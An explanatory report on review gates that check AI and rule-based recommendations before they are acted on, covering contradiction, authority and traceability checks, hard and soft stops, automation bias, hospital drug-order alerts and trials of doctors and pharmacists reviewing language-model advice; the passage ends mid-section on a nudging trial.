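# Reviewing AI recommendations before they are acted on: checks for contradiction, authority and traceability

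## What a review gate is and how to tell whether it works

A review gate is a step between a recommendation and the action it proposes, where a person or a program can let the action proceed, stop it or send it to someone else. Organisations use AI to recommend drugs for hospital patients, denials of insurance cover, refusals of bank loans, welfare debt notices and arrests, and a wrong recommendation can do serious harm if someone acts on it.

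Review gates are older than AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, points out that automated decisions can run on fixed rules with no AI, and much of the practical experience with gates comes from such systems. There is less experience with gates for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks through other software. Ghadamian's *Pre-Governance in Production* describes the academic literature on checking agents before they act as formal, architectural or confined to testbeds, and offers a study of one operator's live system as a start.

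### From prediction to execution

A loan application shows where the gate sits. A model predicts that an applicant has a 12% chance of default. The bank's software compares that figure with a 10% cut-off and recommends a refusal. A recommendation is an output that proposes an action but does not carry it out. A decision is the adoption of a recommendation by a person or system entitled to adopt it, in this case a loan officer. Execution follows when the software records the refusal in the file and sends the letter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) also uses credit to separate these four stages: a model that scores an applicant differs in law and in risk from an agent that declines the application and records the refusal.

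The review gate comes after the recommendation and before it is carried out. When a person decides, review and decision are often the same step, as when the officer who reviews a recommended refusal also adopts it. Software that adopts its own recommendations doesn't pause for review unless someone builds that step into the process.

By testing its model on past loans before deployment, the bank can learn that about 2% of its recommendations are wrong, but not which future applicants the errors will affect. A later audit can find those applicants, perhaps months after the letter went out. A review gate checks each recommendation before the bank acts on it. EDPS considers this the most consequential stage for human oversight, and notes that reviewing a sample of decisions is "inherently retrospective". ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, similarly tells engineers that some controls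 have to run inline, before execution continues, while others can run later for monitoring and review. A gate does not replace testing, though. EDPS warns that organisations neglect testing when they expect a human to catch the errors.

A review gate placed too late can only audit what has already happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which sets out a diagnostic for agents' actions, lists among the failures an approval that "arrives after the decision that mattered". EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. A human assessment may lead to a suspect's release, but only after the arrest.

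### The three checks

A contradiction check compares the recommendation with facts, limits or rules already on record. Suppose the software recommends refusing the loan based on an annual income of $18,000, but payslips the bank has verified show $48,000. The recommendation fails the contradiction check. It passes the authority check because the officer has the mandate to refuse the loan, and it passes the traceability check because the log records the wrong figure, its origin and the rule that led to the recommended refusal.

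The check only compares a recommendation with the record, so a recommendation that agrees with forged payslips passes. Passing also doesn't show that the advice is good, since a trade can stay within every limit on file and still lose money. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) treats a proposed trade's admissibility as separate from its return.

An authority check confirms that the decider has the legal power, mandate and qualification to make this decision. Suppose the software recommends approving a loan of $400,000. Every fact agrees with the file and the log is complete, but the officer on duty may approve no more than $250,000. Only the authority check fails. The recommendation itself may be sound, and the natural remedy is to pass the case to a senior officer.

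The EU's AI Act makes part of this check a legal requirement. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". That authority has to include the power to reject a recommendation, which institutions sometimes leave out. When the exams regulator Ofqual used a grading algorithm in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS. In Poland's public employment service, client advisors could formally override a profiling algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but some local managers discouraged them from doing so or forbade it.

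A traceability check tests whether someone else can reconstruct the inputs, rules, model version and reasons behind a recommendation. Suppose the software recommends a refusal that agrees with everything on file, and the officer has full authority to adopt it, but the bank replaced its scoring model that week and kept no record of which version produced the score. The recommendation fails only the traceability check. The refusal may well be right, but nobody can show the applicant, a court or the bank's auditors why.

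Darapaneni and colleagues describe a full record as an auditable chain from source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation, decision and action to the action's effects. The legal minimum is much lower. Article 26 requires organisations to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates, so far as they control them, for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A log can satisfy that rule and still explain very little. A rationale with references also fails the traceability check if the references do not support it. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that users must be able to determine whether a source supports the specific claim, see why the system selected it, and challenge the output.

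This three-part grouping organises existing practices and is not an established standard. The nearest published match is *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a gate in front of irreversible actions. The gate's records include a contradiction flag, any authority requirement and a revision history. In the paper's example, software forecasts that a channel is open to a rescue boat, a drone then observes an obstruction, and the gate blocks the dispatch while preserving the original forecast and the reason for the hold. Other proposals divide the checks differently. *When Agents Act Unwatched* lists seven questions, including who delegated the action, what evidence connects the request to the result, and how an affected person can obtain a review. *Right-to-Act* (2026) holds that access controls, policy checks and audits all leave out a prior condition, which is whether an AI-generated decision should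 be "allowed to exist as an executable event at all".

A European standard on human oversight is in development. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives the draft's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. The published scope does not mention checks for contradiction, authority or traceability. The British standards body lists a version dated 30 July 2026 as *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*.

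### Stops and reviewers

When a check fails, the gate can impose a soft stop or a hard stop. A soft stop is a warning that the person can dismiss. In the loan example, this could be a message that the stated income conflicts with the payslips, with a button to continue. A hard stop is a block that the person cannot override alone, such as locking the loan file until a supervisor releases it.

The terms "hard stop" and "soft stop" come largely from hospital software, where usage varies. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) counts an alert as a hard stop if it prevents the action altogether or requires a third party to override it. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* distinguishes soft stops, which let a physician proceed after giving a reason, from passive alerts, which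 need only an acknowledgement. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard-stop" for any prompt that a prescriber must answer before moving on. If the prescriber can clear that prompt with one click, it is a soft stop under the stricter definition, so a reported result for "hard stops" means little unless the reader knows who could override them.

A hard stop makes true warnings difficult to ignore, but a false warning makes a correct recommendation wait for a second person. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites an alert that was almost a hard stop and led to clinically important delays in treatment. It seems sensible to keep hard stops for conflicts that are severe and nearly certain, such as a payment above a legal limit, and to use soft stops where the check is often wrong.

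The reviewer at the gate can be a person, a program or both in turn. Programs with fixed rules are good at checking limits and sums. In the experiments in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, leading AI models failed mainly at computation rather than judgment, and a layer of deterministic code removed the computational errors.

A language model can also act as the reviewer, even of its own work. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested models on tax problems into which the researchers had inserted contradictions. When asked to solve such a problem, the model gave a confident answer despite the conflict, but it reported the conflict when asked to check the same input. The paper does not establish why, but suggests that a missing figure prevents the model from taking the next step, while two conflicting figures let it continue, probably by defaulting to one of them.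 This review gate requires one extra call to the model and no further training.

That result does not carry over to every kind of error. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model cannot detect mistakes it makes consistently, because checking draws on the same capabilities as answering. The two findings are compatible because both conflicting figures in the tax problems were in the input, so a second look could find them. If a model has a false belief about tax law, it will rely on that belief when checking too. The second paper also argues that checking addresses correctness, while high-stakes work needs someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. Greater accuracy would not meet that need. A program can run the contradiction check, but it cannot give itself a mandate.

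### Automation bias

Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act names this bias and requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can "remain aware of" the tendency to rely, or over-rely, on what the system produces.

According to EDPS, the bias arises because a recommendation frames the options before the person has considered them, and because people trust a system that handles calculations or specialised data they feel unqualified to question. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against it. Radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate when an AI tool suggested a wrong reading of a mammogram. A reviewer who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has added nothing, and EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement. Its example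 is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. EDPS recommends that an organisation treat a system as if it ran autonomously when people rely on it that heavily.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy on its own. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. A reviewer with thirty seconds per case and a target for cases closed will rely on the AI's recommendation however thorough her briefing was.

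Changing the order of work is more promising. The organisation can have the reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the recommendation. It can also ask two people to judge the same case. EDPS distinguishes between having a second reviewer check the first one's conclusion and having two reviewers assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's view. Only the latter keeps the first reviewer's opinion from influencing the second's. Article 14 has a similar rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

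### Four measures

Four measures show whether a gate works. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the gate flags, where "wrong" means should not go ahead as it stands. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the gate flags. The override rate is the share of flags that the person dismisses. Delay is the time the gate adds before action.

Suppose a gate with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. These numbers and all others in the rest of this section are illustrative.

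| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 flags, 16 are right, or about 14%. The share is low because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate on the correct ones produces more flags than a good catch rate on the wrong ones. If the same gate reviewed a system that errs 200 times in 1,000, it would produce 160 true flags and 80 false ones, and two flags in three would be right. Because of this dependence on how common errors are, known as the base-rate effect, each flag becomes less likely to be right as the underlying AI improves.

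People learn to dismiss alarms that are mostly false. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. If reviewers heed only one true flag in ten, the gate in the table still has a catch rate of 80% but stops an average of only 1.6 errors out of 20.

A high override rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. A perfect reviewer facing the 114 flags would dismiss all 98 false ones, for an override rate of 86%, and stop 16 errors. A reviewer who dismissed nine flags in ten at random would have an override rate of 90% and stop fewer than two. The reviewers differ in the share of true flags they heed, which an organisation can measure only by establishing afterwards which flags were true. A very low rate of disagreement is just as hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén,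 a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also calls the officers' independent judgment into question.

The catch rate is harder to measure because the errors the gate missed look like everything else that passed. Sampling helps little when errors are rare. A random hundred of the 886 unflagged recommendations would contain, on average, less than half an error. Planting known errors is more efficient. Airport-style X-ray screening does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threat items at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the operator whether they found them. A bank could add fabricated refusals with false incomes to the officers' queue, as long as it removed them before any letters went out. This method measures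 the catch rate only for the kinds of error that are planted.

Measuring delay requires at least two figures, because you can't tell from an average who waits. If each flag takes ten minutes to resolve, resolving all 114 takes 19 hours of work, or just over a minute per recommendation when averaged over all 1,000. The applicants behind the 886 unflagged recommendations wait no longer than before. The others wait at least ten minutes, and a hard stop on a Friday afternoon may delay an applicant until Monday.

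### When a gate costs more than it saves

One formula combines these quantities into a net benefit per recommendation:

p·s·h·L − (1 − p)·f·c − k

- p is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- s is the catch rate.
- h is the share of true flags that reviewers heed.
- L is the loss avoided when the gate stops a wrong recommendation.
- f is the false-alarm rate.
- c is the average cost of a false alarm, including the reviewer's time, the delay, and the harm when a reviewer wrongly blocks a correct recommendation.
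- k is the running cost per recommendation, including any delay that the gate adds to every case.

The first term is the gate's saving and the other two are its costs. This example uses the gate from the table, with p = 0.02, s = 0.8 and f = 0.1. It assumes that reviewers heed half the true flags, so h = 0.5, and that L is $1,000, c is $20 and k is $1. The saving is $8.00 per recommendation, false alarms cost $1.96 and running the gate costs $1.00, leaving a net benefit of $5.04. Each row below changes one quantity and holds the others fixed.

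| Change | Net benefit per recommendation | Turns negative when |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.04 | |
| Reviewers heed one true flag in ten (h = 0.1) | −$1.36 | h falls below about 0.19 |
| The AI errs 5 times in 1,000 (p = 0.005) | −$0.99 | p falls below about 0.0075 |
| The gate flags 40% of correct recommendations (f = 0.4) | −$0.84 | f rises above about 0.36 |
| A false alarm costs $80 (c = 80) | −$0.84 | c rises above about $71 |
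| A stopped error saves $300 (L = 300) | −$0.56 | L falls below $370 |
| The gate catches a quarter of errors (s = 0.25) | −$0.46 | s falls below about 0.30 |
| Running the gate costs $7 (k = 7) | −$0.96 | k rises above $6.04 |

The formula suits the contradiction check best. A traceability check often helps later, when someone contests a decision and the organisation can find and repair its mistake, but the formula leaves out that benefit. It also omits the time reviewers spend on true flags. A single average for L is a poor guide where one error in a thousand could ruin the firm or kill a patient, because preventing that error can justify a gate that loses money in an ordinary month.

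The bigger simplification is that the table changes one quantity at a time. A rise in f is likely to lower h, because reviewers who see more false alarms learn to ignore flags. Automation bias lowers h further when reviewers side with the original recommendation against the warning. Where a person spots errors without software flags, the same bias lowers s instead. Suppose the bank widens its rules so that the gate catches 95% of errors rather than 80%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 30% and reviewers, now facing about 300 flags per 1,000 recommendations, heed only one true flag in five. The gate then flags 19 of the 20 wrong recommendations, reviewers stop about four of them, and the net benefit falls from $5.04 to −$3.08.

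## Drug-order warnings in hospitals

Hospitals have used software to check drug orders since at least the 1990s, and have long dealt with checks that produce more warnings than people can heed. Most of these systems apply fixed rules and contain no AI. They usually check orders written by doctors, so a program reviews a person rather than the other way round. Language models have only recently begun to check drug orders.

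### From order to dose

Suppose a doctor orders candesartan, a drug for high blood pressure, through the hospital's computerised physician order entry (CPOE) system. The patient already takes spironolactone, and the two drugs together can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level. The software compares the order with the patient's allergy list, the other drugs on the chart, the latest kidney results and the usual dose range. It finds the pair in its table of interactions, pauses the order and shows a warning.

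The doctor can cancel the order, or override the warning and pick a reason from a menu. If she overrides it, the order goes to a pharmacist, who checks it against the chart and contacts her if something looks wrong. A nurse then gives the drug. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) describes nurses' vigilance as an often overlooked safeguard.

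The software's part is to check whether an order contradicts the patient's record, so it depends entirely on that record. If nobody has entered an allergy, an order for the drug that causes it passes without a warning. If the rule checks only the two drug names and not the potassium result, the warning appears even when the patient's potassium is normal.

### True warnings that need no action

Pharmacists at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany used that pair of drugs as an example of a warning that is correct but irrelevant to a patient with normal potassium. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, measured how common such warnings are. The hospital's rule-based clinical decision support system (CDSS) displayed 1,799 warnings for 160 patients. Two pharmacists independently assessed 647 of them, covering all those the system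 rated severe and all those about duplicate prescriptions.

Of the 647 warnings, 535 were judged factually correct, but only 105 mattered for the patient concerned, and none of those were allergy warnings. A doctor could have correctly dismissed five out of six warnings. Of the incorrect warnings, 28 concerned a potassium risk from products that contain very little potassium, such as a common laxative. The hospital had already tuned the system before introducing it, switching off 12 of its 19 kinds of check.

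The software also missed many problems that pharmacists caught. The pharmacists made 244 interventions on ward rounds, and 158 of them (65%) came from their own review of the patient's drugs rather than from a warning. Doctors accepted 92% of the 244. The software may have missed some problems because of the checks that the hospital had switched off. The figures don't show what share of all problems the software caught, because nobody knows how many both it and the pharmacists overlooked. The pharmacists joined the rounds only once a week, so their advice could come after the patient had taken the drug.

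### Allergy warnings and the patient's own history

False alarms caused by poor records are easiest to see in allergy warnings. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed every drug allergy warning that prescribers saw in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. There were 101,492 warnings for 9,111 patients, about 11 each, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

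Only 9.7% of the warnings involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest involved a related drug, such as codeine for someone with a recorded allergy to morphine. The lists also included ordinary side effects. Nausea, which is not an immune reaction, accounted for 16% of the recorded reactions behind the overridden warnings.

The researchers then checked whether the hospital had given each patient the same drug before, and found that it had in 70% of cases. On its own, this is weak evidence that patients could tolerate the drug, because an earlier dose may have revealed the allergy. In 52% of warnings, the patient had received the drug after someone recorded the allergy, which more strongly suggests that the patient could take it. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy warnings. However, they infer tolerance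 from records that the patient received the drug, and those records do not show how the patient reacted.

Overriding a warning does not correct the entry that caused it. Prescribers chose "Allergy information not correct" as the reason for only 0.4% of overrides, so many doubtful entries probably stayed on file and could trigger the same warning at the next order. The logged reasons are also unreliable. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often anticipate a false warning and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past it. An auditor using the log to trace decisions could therefore attribute reasons to physicians that they never had.

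### Override rates and alert fatigue

An override rate of 98.9% is high even for hospitals. Masud and colleagues cite a systematic review that found override rates of 44% to 97% for allergy warnings, and they report a rate of 81% for all interruptive warnings at their own hospital. Alruwaili and colleagues report rates consistently above 90% for warnings about interactions between drugs in current record systems.

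Override rates like these can reflect careful judgment, as the Erlangen figures show, but they can also reflect alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alarms unread. This happens outside medicine too, as when a Citigroup trader clicked through warnings on a mistaken share order in 2022. There is a hint of alert fatigue in the Alabama data, where prescribers overrode 98.5% of warnings when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. If they had been weighing each warning, one might expect them to override warnings about anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill, noticeably less often than warnings about itching. This isn't proof, since many of these patients may have tolerated the drug whatever the entry said. Masud and colleagues cite research that links inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

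Hospitals may not know whether their staff are exercising judgment or clicking from habit when they respond to a warning. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* reports hospital staff's views on how effective their warnings were. Of the 17 people who answered, eight were negative, seven neutral and two positive, and none offered evidence for their view.

### Effects on prescribing and on patients

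*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review of 69 studies, provides the broadest evidence on whether the warnings work. Prescribing improved in 58 of the studies (84%). Improvement was less common in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in studies that compared prescribing before and after a change or tracked it over time (50 of 56). Most of the non-randomised studies did not account for seasonal variation, and the reviewers caution that studies with positive findings may have been more likely to be published.

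Results differed by type of warning. Where the reviewers could isolate one type, warnings based on laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, dose-range warnings in 6 of 7, and interaction warnings in only 5 of 10. One plausible reason for the difference is that a laboratory result gives the software a current fact about the patient, while an interaction rule may use only two drug names. Allergy warnings helped in all four studies that isolated them, which seems inconsistent with the Alabama figures. However, none of the four was a randomised trial, and a system can prevent some bad orders even if prescribers override nearly all of its warnings.

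Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls, less kidney impairment or a shorter hospital stay. In a randomised trial in Dutch intensive care units, warnings tailored to intensive care reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations, and patients spent less time in the unit. Two studies found no significant effect on patients. Another recorded a rise in surgical infections after its hospital introduced a warning meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics, although the researchers considered the infection rate acceptable. The remaining study tested a near-total block on one drug combination, and an ethics board stopped the trial early.

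### The warfarin trial

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians went ahead anyway. In August 2006, Brian Strom and his colleagues began a randomised trial of a stronger measure, which used rule-based software and no AI. They published the results in 2010, and *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial.

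When a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, the software blocked the order and displayed a message describing the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering in the alert window that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems. The second option didn't involve another person, so the block was only "nearly" a hard stop, in the researchers' words. Clinicians used that option for just seven alerts.

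The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, to one of two groups. The 985 in the intervention group faced the block, while the 986 in the control group continued to receive a phone call from a pharmacist. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered an alert. After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. Clinicians' response to the alerts was best in the first three months and then steadily worsened, although the groups still differed at the end.

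A warning that clinicians could override had achieved much less in another trial by the same team. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested a warning about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians had to respond to it but could then continue. The researchers found no benefit over a standard passive alert (odds ratio 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 2.16, which includes no effect). The two trials involved different drugs, so the contrast only suggests that hard stops work better than soft ones.

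The block also held up treatment that four patients needed, according to the researchers' monthly checks for such cases. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it preventively when they should have. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days. The on-screen message made an exception for urgent need of the antibiotic but not of warfarin. Strom and Schinnar report that the four patients' medical records showed no infection or clotting event that the delays could have caused.

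The university's institutional review board, which oversees the ethics of research on people, nevertheless considered the delays serious enough to end the trial. The trial had run for six of its planned seven months, according to Penn Medicine. The board had initially been so confident in the block that it questioned whether the researchers could ethically leave the control group without it.

The trial doesn't settle whether the block did more good than harm, because it measured how often clinicians heeded the block but not how much harm this prevented. If clinicians in the intervention group had behaved like those in the control group, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have ended with the desired response. About 111 did, 85 more. But the alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the block could have protected at most 52 people, and it delayed or prevented needed treatment for four, or one in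 13. Strom and Schinnar say that weighing the block's benefits against its harms would require a further review of the records of patients who received both drugs, to find out how many were harmed.

The delays also fell on only a handful of patients, who waited for days. Clinicians placed 8,826 orders for one drug or the other during the trial, and the great majority were not blocked. The software could detect that a patient was on both drugs but not how urgently the patient needed either, and the phone call that was supposed to supply this judgment did not prevent the delays.

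Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, he gives prescribing isotretinoin during pregnancy as a suitable case. Isotretinoin is an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, and a pregnant patient is very unlikely to need it urgently, so a false alarm would do little harm. A patient at risk of a clot, however, may need warfarin the same day.

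### Language models as prescription reviewers

A language model can read free text as well as coded entries. In principle, it could detect that the potassium result is normal, or that the patient has taken the drug for years, and so avoid many of the false warnings that fixed rules produce. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models on prescriptions, but none used live orders.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective study of 213 real prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital, so it had no effect on patients' care. Two junior pharmacists reviewed the prescriptions with and without Qwen3-14B, a small open model that ran on the hospital's own server and received the relevant text from each drug's package insert. Senior pharmacists had independently judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

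The other two studies were simulations. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists in Singapore 40 constructed patient cases containing 91 errors. The pharmacists worked with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in 2024. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tested five chatbots, without a pharmacist, on 100 prescriptions with 270 known problems, taken from a Chinese pharmacy competition.

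| Study | Reviewer | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pharmacist alone | 55% of wrong prescriptions | 6% of correct prescriptions |
| Liu and colleagues | Pharmacist with model | 98% | 3.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Model alone | 100% | 9.9% |
| Ong and colleagues | Pharmacist alone | 46% of errors | 48% of flags |
| Ong and colleagues | Pharmacist with model | 61% | 43% of flags |
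| Huang and colleagues | Five chatbots alone | 45% to 70% of problems | Not reported |

The Shanghai results are the most encouraging, because the pharmacists caught more errors in less time without a significant change in false alarms. The model wrongly flagged 15 prescriptions, and the pharmacists dismissed ten of those flags and accepted five. They also dismissed one correct flag. Average review time fell from 2.33 minutes per prescription to 1.12, excluding the 15 to 30 seconds the model needed to process each one beforehand.

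Those results cover only part of what a hospital's warning system has to check. The model had no access to allergies, kidney function or previous medication, and the sample contained no significant drug interactions. Of the 67 separate errors, 51 were drugs that did not suit the recorded diagnosis. The study therefore does not show whether the model would have handled the candesartan order well. Errors were also unusually common, at 29% of prescriptions. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of prescriptions contained errors, the share of the model's flags that were right would fall from about 80% to 35%, another example of the base-rate effect.

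The Singapore study's apparent gain in errors caught, from 46% to 61%, could be due to chance, because the differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Pharmacists with the model caught 66% of errors that could cause serious harm, compared with 52% for the model alone. But the share of dosing errors that pharmacists caught fell from 52% to 43% when they had the model's help. Ong and colleagues point to similar findings among radiologists. The drop looks like automation bias, though the number of cases was small.

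In the competition test, Kimi found the most problems and ChatGPT the fewest. The ChatGPT version was gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do. The five chatbots detected between 30% and 73% of drug interactions. The answer key listed only problems, and Huang and colleagues left incorrect extra findings out of the main results, so a chatbot that objected to everything would have scored well.

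Giving a model reference text seems to help in some settings. In Shanghai, giving the model package inserts reduced the number of prescriptions on which it made a false statement from 42 to 10, and eight of the remaining ten involved drug interactions. In Singapore, retrieved documents improved most of the models but not the strongest one. Reference text can also make a model's conclusions traceable. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) objects that a language model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, where nobody can trace a conclusion to a source document. The Shanghai system linked each flag to evidence from the package insert, so a pharmacist could check the claim before acting on it.

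*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends sending every model alert to a clinician and never letting the model change a prescription itself. That safeguard works for prescriptions the model flags. Liu and colleagues worry that a busy pharmacist may give unflagged prescriptions less scrutiny, and they recommend auditing those prescriptions regularly. Their experiment could not test this danger because the model flagged all 62 wrong prescriptions, so the pharmacists never had to find an error it had missed.

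## Doctors reviewing advice from language models

When a doctor asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT for a diagnosis, she is often the only person who checks the answer before it affects the patient. No warning appears if the advice is wrong, so she has to notice that it conflicts with the symptoms, the test results or what she knows about the disease. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, points out that this arrangement assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they sometimes don't.

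Researchers mostly use vignettes to test doctors who review advice from language models. A vignette is a written description of a patient's history, examination and test results, so researchers can plant errors in the advice without endangering anyone.

### A trial with planted errors

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan ran a trial between June and August 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into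 three of the six. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

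The score for each case covered the three possible diagnoses a physician named, the findings for and against each, the single most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis and each correct finding earned one point, and each next step earned up to one point. The choice of most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate answer, 9 if it was reasonable and none if it was wrong. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

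If each of the three diagnoses could earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the maximum was 30 points, and the final choice made up 60% of the score. A physician who reasoned well but adopted the model's wrong diagnosis would score 40% instead of 100%. After adjustment, physicians with flawed advice scored 18.3 percentage points lower on the final choice, which would account for about 11 percentage points of the 14-point gap in total score.

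The 14 points probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. If the averages cover all six cases, as the registered plan implies, half of them came with sound advice in both groups. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors. The score also doesn't measure how often doctors caught errors, because a doctor who spotted one but had no better idea would still have lost points.

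### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

The lower scores might reflect the effect of wrong information in general, not a bias specific to automation. A confident colleague or a misprinted textbook might have misled the physicians just as badly.

The trial can't separate the two explanations, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. Researchers would need further groups who read the same recommendations, sound or flawed, but believed that a human colleague had written them. Suppose flawed advice lowers physicians' scores by 14 points when they believe it comes from ChatGPT. If their scores also fall by 14 points when they believe it comes from a colleague, they are no more susceptible to flawed advice from a machine. If their scores fall by only 6 points, the other 8 are due to automation bias.

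The trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, so the gap in scores includes both the harm done by the errors and the missed benefit of sound advice. Measuring the harm alone would require a group that received no advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 80%, flawed advice lowered scores by about 7 points and sound advice raised them by about 5.

Much of the older evidence has a similar weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. They showed 27 radiologists suggested readings of mammograms that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures compare right suggestions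 with wrong ones, so they don't show whether the same suggestions from a colleague would have had a different effect.

A missed error does patients the same harm whatever its cause, but the remedy may differ. If doctors trust machines too much, telling them how often the machine is wrong should help. If any confident suggestion can mislead them, having them form their own view before they see the machine's makes more sense.

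### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In a later trial, the same team tried telling physicians how far to trust the model's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues report it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, and this time both groups received them. Physicians again chose whether to consult the advice.

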